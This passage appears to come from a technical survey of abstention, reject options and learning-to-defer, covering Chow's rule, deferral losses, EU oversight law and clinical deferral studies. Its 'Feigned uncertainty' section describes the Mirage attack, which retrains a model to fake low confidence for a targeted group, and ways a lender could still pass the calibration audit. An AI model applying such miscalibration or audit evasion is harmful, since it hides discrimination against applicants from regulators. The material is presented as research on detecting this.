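The comparison with a fuse is imperfect because a fuse is a passive safeguard and a reject option is an active one. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish passive safeguards, which rely on physical principles and fail into a safe state, from active ones, which depend on less reliable mechanisms to detect and correct a hazard. Excess current melts a fuse's wire directly, whereas a reject option usually relies on a confidence score from the same network whose errors it should catch. A misleading feature in the input can therefore cause both a wrong answer and high confidence in it. Hansson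 recommends independent barriers so that the failure of one does not disable the next.

A novelty rejector withholds an answer unless the input resembles the training data. It is machine learning's closest counterpart to a dead man's handle, which stops a train unless the driver keeps signalling that they are awake.

Other researchers soon adopted Varshney's argument. *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (2019), a paper on systems that combine software with physical machinery, suggests falling back on a human operator or a traditional program without machine learning. It also warns that the confidence score can be misleading. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies Varshney's categories to cars and defines safe fail as keeping the vehicle in a safe state when a failure occurs. By that definition, withholding an answer is not enough, because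 something else still has to keep the car safe.

### Fields that rarely cited one another

Neither Varshney's 2016 paper, which has 20 references, nor the longer paper with Alemzadeh, which has 54, cites Chow. For the reject option, both cite a 2013 paper that Varshney coauthored. They also don't cite the tests of reading machines, which had measured how many correct answers a system must withhold to prevent one error.

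Histories of the subject tend to start late. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) dates the idea to the 1970s and Chow's second paper. Hendrickx and colleagues also start from 1970 in their introduction, though they later cite a 1958 paper by Flores. The 2017 paper called selective classification new to deep networks, 25 years after *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992).

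Researchers sometimes solved the same problem twice under different names. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* describes two main approaches to ambiguity rejection: "learning to reject", which it traces to Chow, and "selective prediction", which it traces to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. Chow had already considered both a fixed cost and a fixed reject rate in 1957, but Franc and colleagues did not publish their proof connecting the two approaches until 2021.

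Philosophers have long debated when to suspend judgment, but according to Schuster they had not studied classifiers that abstain. Varshney treats user experience design separately from the reject option, classing it as a procedural safeguard along with audits and training, even though the reject option depends on a person who must understand why a case was referred to them.

Reference lists are only rough evidence of what researchers knew, and the separation was incomplete. The SelectiveNet paper, for example, cites Hellman's 1970 work on nearest neighbors and other researchers' later work on support vector machines.

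### Asking for help in unfamiliar conditions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) reached a similar position by considering autonomous agents. One of its examples is a cleaning robot trained on factory floors. In an office, the robot might use cleaning materials that are too harsh or, never having seen a pet, try to wash one with soap. The paper's goals for a system in new conditions are that it should often perform well, and that it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person for help.

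A central concern of the paper is silent failure. For example, a classifier may give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags it for inspection. A safety check that is itself a trained model can also fail when the data change. Many detection methods assume, as PQ learning does, that only the mix of inputs changes and the correct answer for each input stays the same. The paper objects that nobody can test this assumption without labels from the new conditions. It discusses an alternative, a program that estimates a model's error rate from unlabeled data without needing to find the right answers. In completely foreign conditions, the program need only report that the error rate is high.

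The paper also considers what should happen after detection. When the output is complicated, such as a full translation or a plan, it may be unclear what to ask a person, and there may be no time to ask. An agent that explores by trial and error may act too often or too quickly for people to check its actions. It would have to judge which actions are risky enough to need approval and find something safe to do while it waits. A quadcopter can experiment when it is far above the ground because a person or another program has time to rescue it.

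An agent can do things a classifier can't, such as moving closer to the speaker in a noisy room or trying a dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled setting first. The paper notes that researchers had methods for choosing conservative actions under uncertainty but had apparently not yet combined them with detectors of unfamiliar conditions.

### Human oversight in law

Varshney and Alemzadeh pointed out that safety in machine learning was becoming a legal matter. They cited the European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018 and restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". A reject option does not by itself meet such a rule. A lender's model that decides 85% of applications and passes the other 15% to staff still decides most of them without a person.

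The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with stopping and overriding more directly. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and education. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output, choose not to use the system in a particular situation, and bring it to a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article does not require a model to abstain when it is uncertain. A provider could use abstention to show overseers which outputs to check, but overseers must be able to override confident outputs too.

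### When abstention reduces harm

Suppose a model has a probability p_m of being wrong on a case and the fallback has a probability p_f. A wrong answer does harm H, and withholding the model's answer does harm D, for example through delay. Abstaining reduces the expected harm if

p_f × H + D < p_m × H

In the example of the hundred cases, the model is wrong on 40% of the hard cases, 10% of the middling ones and 1% of the easy ones. If the fallback is wrong 5% of the time on each kind and delay does no harm, the system should hand over the hard and middling cases but keep the easy ones, because handing those over would raise the chance of an error from 1% to 5%. If delay does a tenth as much harm as an error, only the hard cases are worth handing over. Dividing the left side by H gives p_f + D/H, which is Chow's rejection cost c. Calling abstention safe therefore implies that c is low and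 that the rejector finds the cases where p_m is high.

These claims depend on the score ranking the model's errors below its correct answers, at least roughly, on the cases that arise in use. Testing this requires labeled cases from the real setting, including unusual ones. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a crash that killed the driver of a car on autopilot, which did not brake for a white truck against a bright sky. Handing control to the driver could have helped only if the system had detected the problem in time.

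The fallback must also do better than the model on the cases it receives. A radiologist's accuracy on ordinary scans does not establish their accuracy on rejected ones. A hospital can test this by taking rejected scans whose diagnoses later became certain and mixing them into the radiologist's normal work.

Even a good fallback needs time and capacity. Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases a day and rejects 15% of them. At four minutes per case, reviewing the 1,500 rejects takes 100 hours, a full day's work for about 13 people. If conditions change and the reject rate doubles, the same staff fall behind by more than 1,400 cases a day. Rejects may increase just when something has gone wrong and people are busiest. An attacker can also increase them deliberately. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lorenz and colleagues in which tampering with the training data made many inputs trigger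 the fallback.

Whether abstaining is harmless depends on what the system is doing. If the software in a parked car cannot determine whether the road behind is clear, the car can stay where it is, and the passengers lose a few minutes. If the software abstains at 100 km/h and the driver needs five seconds to take over, the car travels about 139 meters without a reliable decision. Hard braking could stop it in about 55 meters, but a car stopped in a fast lane is also a hazard. A moving car therefore needs a backup that can keep steering and find a safe place to stop.

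Varshney and Alemzadeh make the same distinction by time scale. Manual review suits decisions that can wait, while systems that act within milliseconds can use only something like a dead man's switch that stops them in a reasonable way. For surgical robots, they list switching to ordinary surgery, rescheduling the operation and restarting the system as fallbacks. Patients have suffered interrupted procedures and minor injuries despite such mechanisms. An engineer can test this condition in a simulator by forcing the system to abstain at the worst possible moments and recording what happens.

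Finally, the operator must act in good faith. The calculation assumes that a model abstains because it is likely to be wrong, but the operator may make it abstain for other reasons.

### Feigned uncertainty

*Confidential Guardian* gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Refusing them openly could attract regulators' attention, so the lender labels their cases "uncertain" and sends them into a complicated review or asks for burdensome documents until many applicants give up. Its records show few refusals, and the policy looks cautious.

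Rabanser and colleagues built an attack, called Mirage, to show that this is practical. The lender first trains an ordinary model and then continues training with a different target for the chosen group. With C classes, the target probabilities are

correct class: ε + (1 − ε) / C

every other class: (1 − ε) / C

With two classes and ε = 0.2, the model learns to give the correct class a probability of 0.6. The correct class still ranks first, so accuracy hardly changes, but a threshold of 0.8 now rejects nearly everyone in the group. The lender can still see the model's real prediction.

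The table shows results from tests of the attack on several datasets. The gap is the difference between confidence and accuracy among cases in the confidence range that the attack targets. The last column gives the approximate time the proposed audit would take to check 1,000 cases, calculated from the reported time per case.

| Task | Targeted group | Share of cases | Accuracy before and after | Gap | Audit time |
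|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, seeking a home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 11 points | 7 minutes |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 9 points | 12 minutes |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 33 points | 3.9 days |

An audit of accuracy alone would miss all three attacks. The audit in *Confidential Guardian* looks for cases where the model is right much more often than its confidence implies. It works as follows:

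1. The lender commits to one model, so that it cannot substitute another during the audit.
2. The model processes a set of labeled reference cases supplied by the auditor.
3. The lender proves that the confidence scores came from the committed model.
4. The program groups the cases by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group.
5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is within a tolerance fixed in advance.

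The lender uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, so the auditor never sees the model's internal numbers. Proving that the model computed its scores correctly would not be enough. Rabanser and colleagues showed mathematically that an owner can alter a network so that its confidence changes only in a chosen region. The scores would then be false even though the model computed them correctly, so the audit also compares them with actual results.

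In the loan data, the model was right on about 94% of the targeted group. An attack aimed at a confidence of 0.6 should therefore create a gap of about 34 points between accuracy and confidence, but the measured gap was 11, probably because applicants the model was genuinely uncertain about fell into the same confidence range. An auditor with a tolerance of 15 points would have missed the attack. A much stricter tolerance requires more data, because with only 25 cases at a confidence of 0.6, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about ten points.

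The reference cases must also include people from the targeted group. A random sample of 1,000 loan cases would contain only about 22 applicants from that group, and detection became less reliable when the researchers removed such cases from the reference data. An auditor can collect extra cases from groups that seem likely targets, but a lender can target a group defined by an unusual combination of features. Large models add another difficulty, as the age-prediction audit shows.

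A failed audit does not prove bad intent, since models can become poorly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat failure as a reason to investigate further. A lender acting in bad faith could also pass the audit. It could make the model worse for a group, for instance by removing information that separates reliable borrowers from unreliable ones, and then accurately report low confidence, though this would at least make the lender's own predictions less accurate. The lender could also leave the scores unchanged and let applications on which the model abstains wait for months, which a calibration audit cannot detect.

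## Learning when to hand a case to a person

Chow's rule takes no account of who receives a rejected case, so it can add errors when that person struggles with the same cases as the machine. Suppose someone reviews the hundred cases from the earlier example and is right with probability 0.97 on the easy ones, 0.95 on the middling ones and 0.55 on the hard ones. The expected errors are:

| Cases | Machine | Person |
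|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 25 middling | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 15 hard | 6.0 | 6.75 |
| All 100 | 9.1 | 9.8 |

Under Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2, the machine hands over the 15 hard cases. This gives 0.6 + 2.5 + 6.75 = 9.85 errors, more than either the machine or the person makes alone. Handing over the 25 middling cases instead gives 0.6 + 1.25 + 6.0 = 7.85. No threshold on the machine's confidence can produce this division, because the machine is less confident on the hard cases and would hand those over too. With a threshold, the lowest total is 8.6 errors, from handing over all 40 middling and hard cases.

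*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes deferral based on the model's confidence as the simplest way to divide cases between people and machines. Dividing them better requires information about the person as well as the machine.

### Training on the errors of the whole system

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model on the errors of the whole system and called this "learning to defer". (The conference version followed in 2018.) Their model either predicts or outputs PASS. After a PASS, an outside decision-maker such as a judge or a doctor decides, often with information that the model lacks. The two kinds of training differ in one term:

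rejection loss = model's loss if it answers, or a constant γ if it passes

deferral loss = model's loss if it answers, or the decision-maker's loss if it passes

Fixed-cost rejection is a special case of deferral in which the person has the same expected loss on every case and each deferral adds a suitable fixed penalty. For example, a rejection cost of 0.2 could combine the person's 5% error rate with a penalty of 0.15 for their time.

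In an example from Madras and colleagues, a model that often misses melanomas without pigment should still diagnose such cases itself if the doctor misses them even more often.

They tested the idea on two datasets. In COMPAS, the model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and in Heritage Health, whether a patient has other serious illnesses. They simulated every decision-maker with a second neural network that received one extra piece of information. The simulated decision-makers had error rates of 24% on COMPAS and 16% on Heritage Health, compared with 29% and 21% for an ordinary model. On COMPAS, the extra information was whether the defendant later reoffended violently. This reveals the correct answer for violent reoffenders, and no judge could know it when making the decision.

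Madras and colleagues simulated an inconsistent decision-maker by flipping 30% of its answers for one group (younger defendants in COMPAS, male patients in the health data). This made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The deferring model learned to hand over fewer cases from the group with flipped answers and more from the other group. On COMPAS, handing over cases improved the system's accuracy up to a deferral rate of about 40%, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone.

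A third simulated decision-maker treated Black and non-Black defendants very differently. The deferring model compensated by handing over cases from the two groups at different rates, which gave a better combination of accuracy and equal error rates than fixed-cost rejection. The training loss needed an extra term that penalizes differences between the groups' error rates. Without it, training only minimizes errors, and nothing discourages the model from deferring to a biased decision-maker who is accurate on average.

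### Dividing up doctors' time

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied a similar division of labor with grades from real doctors. The task was to find diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. Several doctors had graded each test photograph independently. A group of doctors had then discussed it and agreed on a grade, which served as the correct answer.

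Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on about 4%, but the doctors were less likely than the algorithm to make an error on about 5% of the images. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Raghu and colleagues trained two more networks, one to predict the algorithm's errors and one to predict disagreement among the doctors, which they used as a sign of human error. They then ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions.

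Part of the gain came from using the doctors' freed time on the remaining images. If a hospital has enough doctors to grade each image once and the algorithm takes two thirds of the images, three doctors can grade each of the others. If each doctor is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. Doctors often struggle with the same images, so the gain would be smaller. Raghu and colleagues avoided assuming independence by sampling from grades that doctors had given.

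Ranking the images by the true difference in error rates gave much larger gains. No hospital could do this, but the result suggests that better predictions of who will make a mistake might help more than a slightly better diagnostic network.

The algorithm also made no errors on the 35% of images where it was most certain. Ranking the images by the two error predictions increased this share to 44%. A hospital that judged a machine's error ten times as bad as a doctor's could therefore automate a large part of the work, though an algorithm that makes no errors on a test set may still make some on new patients. The doctors graded stored photographs without knowing that an algorithm would select some of them, so the study does not show how they would behave in a clinic that sent them only difficult images.

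### Comparing two probabilities

The best rule for deferral applies the earlier comparison of expected harms to each input. For an input x, let m(x) be the posterior probability of the machine's best answer, and let a(x) be the probability that the person will be right. Their chances of error are 1 − m(x) and 1 − a(x), so if every error costs the same and consulting the person is free, the system should defer when

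a(x) ≥ m(x)

In the hundred cases, the person is more accurate than the machine only on the middling group, 0.95 to 0.9. If each consultation also adds a fixed penalty c₀, the system should defer only when 1 − m(x) exceeds 1 − a(x) + c₀. At c₀ = 0.06, deferring a middling case has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11, compared with 0.1 for the machine, so the machine should answer every case.

The person may have information that the machine lacks, such as the patient's history. Even then, the rule needs only a(x), the person's average accuracy over all cases that look the same to the machine. For example, the machine might have a 50% chance of being right about a scan, while a doctor who knows the patients' histories correctly diagnoses 95% of patients whose scans look the same to the machine. In that case, a(x) is 0.95.

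One way to apply the rule is to train the machine as usual, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two models' estimates, much as Raghu and colleagues did. With enough data and flexible enough models, this leads to the best possible division of cases between machine and person, but a simple model can waste capacity on cases the person will handle anyway.

Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gives an example with two groups of patients and a classifier that can draw only one straight boundary. No straight line can separate the two classes in the larger group, but the expert classifies that group perfectly. A classifier trained on all the patients has to fit both groups and may separate the classes in neither. The best classifier fits its line to the smaller group only and leaves the larger group to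 the expert.

### A training loss with two targets

Mozannar and Sontag derived a surrogate loss that trains the classifier and the deferral decision together. The network has one output for each class and one for deferral, and converts them into probabilities that add up to one. For a training example with correct class y, the loss is

−log p(y) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

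The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the correct class. The second term applies only if the expert answered this example correctly, and it falls as the probability of deferral rises. If the expert was wrong, training therefore lowers the probability of deferral along with those of the wrong classes. If the expert was right, the two terms compete, and the loss is lowest when the correct class and deferral each have a probability of 0.5.

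Over many similar examples, the competition settles in proportion to how often each option is right. The loss is lowest when

p(class k) = (posterior probability of k) / (1 + a(x))

p(defer) = a(x) / (1 + a(x))

Both have the same denominator, so deferral has the highest probability exactly when a(x) exceeds the largest posterior. If the hundred cases belong to a two-class problem, the ideal outputs are:

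| Cases | Likelier class | Other class | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.503 | 0.005 | 0.492 | Machine answers |
| Middling | 0.462 | 0.051 | 0.487 | Person answers |
| Hard | 0.387 | 0.258 | 0.355 | Machine answers |

The loss is consistent and works with any existing network once one extra output is added. Training requires the expert's answer for each example as well as the correct answer.

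A designer can also multiply the first term by a weight α on the examples the expert got right. A weight below 1 focuses training on the expert's mistakes, but the consistency proof holds only for α = 1. In 200 trials on artificial data with two groups and a simulated expert, a linear model with α = 0, which the proof doesn't cover, was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the method that trains two models separately. With α at 0.5 or 1, it only matched that method.

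On CIFAR-10, the simulated expert was perfect on some of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. Joint training beat separate training by about one percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images, the gap grew to almost eight points, 70.1% against 62.3%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this partly to training one network instead of two. They also trained a network with their own version of Madras and colleagues' loss, and it never learned to defer in this test. The network soon fitted its training images almost perfectly, so its training loss fell toward zero while the expert's stayed constant.

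Combining a person with a machine can also make a system less fair than either alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested this by comparing how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged as offensive. The classifier's error rate was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English, while the gap was 3 points for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system deferred by comparing separately trained confidence estimates, the gap rose to 44.9 points. With another simulated expert, who made more errors on the other tweets, it was 15.1 points. Joint training did not reduce the gap significantly.

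### Estimates above 100%

A hospital may want to know how likely the doctor is to be right, and not only who should decide. In theory Mozannar and Sontag's network provides this estimate. Solving the formula for p(defer) gives

a(x) = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer))

For the middling cases, the formula gives the correct expert accuracy, 0.487 / 0.513 = 0.95. But if training produces a deferral probability of 0.6, the formula gives 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, an impossible accuracy of 150%. The deferral probability should be at most 0.5, even for a perfect expert, but the network can output anything up to 1.

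In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right on 75% of images from five CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the other five. The estimated probability that the expert was right exceeded 100% on 39.4% of the test images. Capping the estimate at 100% still left an average calibration error of 7.6 percentage points and made the expert appear certain to be right in many cases.

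They replaced the shared probabilities with separate yes-or-no questions, one for each class and one for whether the expert will be right. The output for the expert question is an estimate between 0 and 1, and the system defers when it is higher than the output for every class. This loss is also consistent. The average calibration error fell to 3.0 points, and accuracy was similar or better.

Verma and Nalisnick also tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. The "expert" was another neural network, which received details such as the patient's age and was right 74% of the time. The new loss gave much better estimates of that network's errors. It is unknown whether it would estimate a dermatologist's errors equally well, since people may make mistakes for reasons that aren't visible in the image.

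### The cost of asking

Consulting an expert usually costs something even if the answer is right. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that adding a fixed cost c₀ to these losses can damage the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag's loss, in a slightly simplified form, becomes

−log p(y) − c₀ × (sum of log p(k) over all classes k) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

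The middle term rewards the network for giving some probability to every class. With many classes, the combined reward for the wrong ones can outweigh the reward for the correct one. Suppose there are 100 classes, c₀ is 0.1, the image leaves no doubt about the correct class, and the expert is always wrong on such images. The ideal output is then 1.1 / 11 = 0.1 for the correct class and 0.1 / 11, or about 0.009, for each wrong class. Without the fixed cost, the correct class would get a probability of 1.

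The correct class still ranks first, so the loss remains consistent, but consistency describes what happens with unlimited data. On a finite sample, a gap of 0.09 is much easier to miss than a gap of 1. When Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small network to defer to a larger one on CIFAR-100, the small network's accuracy on its training images fell substantially as c₀ rose. Verma and Nalisnick's loss had the same problem.

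One repair is to train with c₀ = 0 and add the cost afterward. The network estimates its own chance of error and the expert's, and the system defers when the network's chance exceeds the expert's by more than c₀. A designer can then change the cost without retraining. Alternatively, the designer can freeze the classifier and train a new rejector with the cost included. Either way, the cost affects the decision to defer but not the classifier.

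The second repair resembles the two-stage training that worked well for fixed-cost rejection. It has the same drawback, because a frozen classifier cannot specialize in the cases it will keep.

### Missing a perfect division

Consistency also guarantees little for simple models. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) built an artificial problem in which a linear classifier and a linear rejector, each using one straight boundary, could work with a simulated person and make no errors. None of the earlier methods they tested, including Mozannar and Sontag's loss, Verma and Nalisnick's loss, and separate training, found a good pair.

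They also proved that the problem is hard for any method. Suppose the person always answers "no", and the correct answer is "yes" only for inputs on the right side of both of two hidden lines. A rejector can hand over everything on the wrong side of the first line, where "no" is correct, and a classifier can use the second line to decide the rest. This pair makes no errors, but finding it requires finding both lines at once. Complexity theorists had already shown that no fast algorithm can do this reliably, or even guarantee an error rate slightly below 50%, unless two complexity classes called NP and RP are equal. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are. Without deferral, a computer can quickly find a single line that separates the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs, if one exists.

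For datasets of moderate size, Mozannar and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimization problem that commercial software can solve exactly. With 1,000 training examples, the program has 2,000 yes-or-no variables and 4,000 constraints. Solving it gives the linear pair with the fewest training errors, even when no pair is perfect, provided that no training examples lie too close to the pair's boundaries.

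For larger datasets, they proposed a surrogate loss called RealizableSurrogate. If a perfect pair exists, minimizing this loss finds a pair with almost no errors. The hardness result still applies, so no fast algorithm is guaranteed to reach the minimum.

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao describes finding a loss with both properties as a problem they left open. Mao and colleagues found such losses for a single expert in 2024, according to *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026). *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extended the result to several experts. It points out that earlier losses for several experts could miss a perfect division because they were built from single-expert losses with the same fault.

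### Several experts

With several experts, the best rule compares the machine's largest posterior class probability with each expert's probability of being right and gives the case to whichever has the highest. A common training method gives the network one output for each expert and adds a term to Mozannar and Sontag's loss for every expert who was right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* why this method works badly with many experts.

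All the outputs still have to add up to one. Suppose eight people are each right on 95% of the middling cases. The machine's ideal output for its best answer is 0.9 / (1 + 8 × 0.95) = 0.105, and the output for each person is 0.110. With one person, the outputs were 0.462 and 0.487. Adding seven people shrinks the gap from 2.6 percentage points to 0.6, although it does not change the decision.

Adding experts also distorts how much weight each example gets in training. If six of eight experts are right about an example, it counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training. Examples that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training gives too little weight to the cases where the choice between machine and expert matters most.

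An earlier fix, PiCCE, rewards only the correct expert who already has the highest score, so the other correct experts lose probability. An expert who starts slightly ahead by chance can stay ahead, and a specialist in a rare condition may never get any cases. Montreuil and colleagues also object to a 2025 loss from Mao and colleagues, which rewards the total probability given to all correct options. That loss can lead to the right choice, but it does not estimate each expert's accuracy.

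Their own method gives the classes probabilities that add up to one and gives each expert a separate yes-or-no output. Verma and Nalisnick's approach already separated the experts this way, but it also split the classes into separate questions. In tests against current methods, the new method was the only one that remained stable as the number of experts grew, kept using rare specialists, and improved on the classifier alone on every real dataset. These included CIFAR-10H, which contains labels from real crowdworkers. The tests of individual faults used artificial data.

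An expert's accuracy also depends on what information they receive, so *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* lets the system choose an expert and an information source together. Suppose doctor A is wrong on 20% of a group of patients without a laboratory report and 8% with it, while doctor B is wrong on 15% without it and 14% with it. If we count each report as 0.05 errors, the best choice is doctor A with the report, for a total of 0.13. Choosing the doctor first, based on error rates without the report, would lead to doctor B without the report, for a total of 0.15.

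When the fallback is a program, a designer can train it too. Liu and colleagues train several classifiers together with a router that chooses among them. The router can pick one directly, or the system can run them in a cascade, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources and deciding after each whether to continue. If three models need 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10 units of resources, choosing the third directly takes 0.10 units, and reaching it through the cascade takes 0.14. But the cascade can use the results of the first two models to decide whether to run the third, so each decision must account for how well the later models are likely to perform.

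### Limited time

An expert who can review only a few cases should receive those where they help most, so cases should be ranked by a(x) − m(x), the expert's chance of being right minus the machine's. Suppose the person in the example has time for ten cases. Sending ten middling cases prevents 0.05 errors each and lowers the total from 9.1 to 8.6. Sending the ten cases where the machine is least certain raises the total to 9.6.

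Mozannar and colleagues' exact method can include a limit on the share of cases it defers, and Verma and Nalisnick tested their loss under different limits. Such a limit doesn't cap the daily workload, which still grows with the number of patients. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, consider budgets for several experts. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, cite 2024 work by Lykouris and Weng on human review with a queue, where each new referral can delay the others.

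### Missing expert answers

Most of these methods need both the correct answer and an expert's answer for every training example. For a hospital, this could mean paying a radiologist to read thousands of scans whose diagnoses are already known. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to use fewer expert answers. They had expert answers for only 5,000 images, and another 50,000 had just the correct labels. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when the expert would be wrong, then used its predictions in place of the missing expert answers.

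The expert's answers were random draws from labels that about fifty crowdworkers had given each image in CIFAR-10H. The simulated expert therefore made human mistakes, although no single person had produced them. The results on new images were:

| Method | Correct overall | Answered by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Filled-in expert answers, joint training | 96.3% | 51.7% |
| Joint training in two steps, without filling in | 96.0% | 60.8% |
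| Separate training | 95.1% | 79.5% |
| Expert alone | 95.2% | 0% |

Filling in the missing answers gave the highest accuracy, but it sent far more images to the expert than separate training did, with about 23 additional referrals for each additional error it prevented. Separate training was slightly less accurate than the expert alone but saved about four fifths of the expert's work. Which system is better depends on the cost of that work.

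Missing information can also make estimates unnecessarily noisy. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* considers training records that contain only some of the information sources an expert might use. If each record contains one of K sources, chosen at random, a standard correction for the missing sources multiplies part of the noise by K. The paper reduces this noise by using the answers one expert gives without extra information as a reference on every record.

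Suppose the reference expert is wrong 20% of the time. Another option is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong. The other option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. Records without the other option's results still help to estimate how often the reference is wrong. The method assumes that an expert always gives the same answer when given the same information. A program does, but a doctor may give different answers to the same scan on different days.

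### Experts who change

A system trained on one radiologist's decisions may later send cases to another. Madras and colleagues suggested training on decisions from many people, since people often make similar mistakes, but they did not test this with real decision-makers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* cites a 2024 method by Tailor and colleagues for deferring to a population of experts.

Dang and colleagues consider a system that learns while it is in use and whose experts may change over time. Doctors, for example, may be available only during their shifts and may become less accurate when they are tired. For each case, the system receives a list of available experts, then either answers itself or defers to one of them. It gets feedback only on whether the chosen answer was right and what it cost, not on how the other experts would have done.

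To keep learning about all its options, the system sometimes chooses one at random. Dang and colleagues compare its total loss over T cases with that of the best fixed linear rule, chosen with hindsight. Under their assumptions, the expected extra loss grows at most in proportion to

N^(3/2) × T^(2/3)

where N is the number of classes plus the number of experts. The average extra loss per case therefore shrinks toward zero, but it can do so slowly. With ten classes, five experts and every other constant set to 1, the limit on the average extra loss is still about 0.6 per case after a million cases. The actual loss may be far lower, and under a further condition the limit shrinks faster.

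The experts can come and go, but the system must have a full list of them from the start. Anyone added later has no learned score. The system also needs feedback on whether each answer was right, which in medicine can take months or never arrive.

The random choices are a more serious safety problem. The system chooses at random among possible answers as well as experts, so a medical system would occasionally give a random diagnosis. A hospital could restrict the random choices to qualified doctors, but the system would then learn less about when its own answers are reliable.

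## What happens after the machine hands over

In most tests of deferral, no person receives the deferred cases. Researchers either simulate the expert with a program, as Madras and colleagues did, or look up an answer that somebody gave earlier. Looking up answers takes little effort, since a hospital's archive may hold thousands of decisions along with the diagnoses that later proved correct. But researchers who do this assume that people decide a deferred case the same way they would in their ordinary work. A few experiments have tested that assumption by giving cases to people and recording what they do.

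### Replaying breast screening in Germany

In German breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulates a system in which a neural network takes over part of one radiologist's reading. The network scores each mammogram from 0 to 1 for signs of cancer, and the system compares the score with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, the system files a normal report. If it is between the two, the radiologist decides without seeing it. If it is above the upper threshold, a "safety net" warns the radiologist before they can dismiss the case as normal.

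For the middle group, the simulation used decisions that radiologists had made years earlier without AI. For the rest, it assumed that radiologists would accept every normal report and every warning. The main test used stored mammograms from two screening sites whose data had not been used in training, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal results. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women cleared.

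| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Network alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Network with referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The network was less accurate than a radiologist overall but more accurate on the mammograms it was sure about, so the combination was more accurate than either alone. The combination also correctly cleared 63% of the mammograms without a radiologist. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have a cancer that screening can detect, it would find one or two more cancers than a single radiologist and avoid about 100 false alarms.

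The archive contained only cancers that screening had found, so at least one of the two original readers had caught each of them. The simulation can therefore show the network catching cancers that one reader missed, but not cancers that both missed. Leibig and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how radiologists would react to the system, who might, for instance, dismiss a correct warning. Vara, a company that employs several of the researchers, funded the study.

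### Learning from past opinions

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) works with a finished diagnostic program and does not retrain it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe how it learns when to defer. It needs three facts about each past case: the program's score, the clinicians' opinion, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. It then works as follows:

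1. Sort the past cases into four groups: cancers the clinicians found, cancers they missed, healthy people they cleared, and healthy people they wrongly flagged.
2. For each group, draw a smooth curve showing how common each score is.
3. At each score, estimate how sensitivity and specificity would change if the system followed the clinicians instead of the program.
4. Defer at the scores where the change is an improvement, given a chosen weight for each of the two measures.

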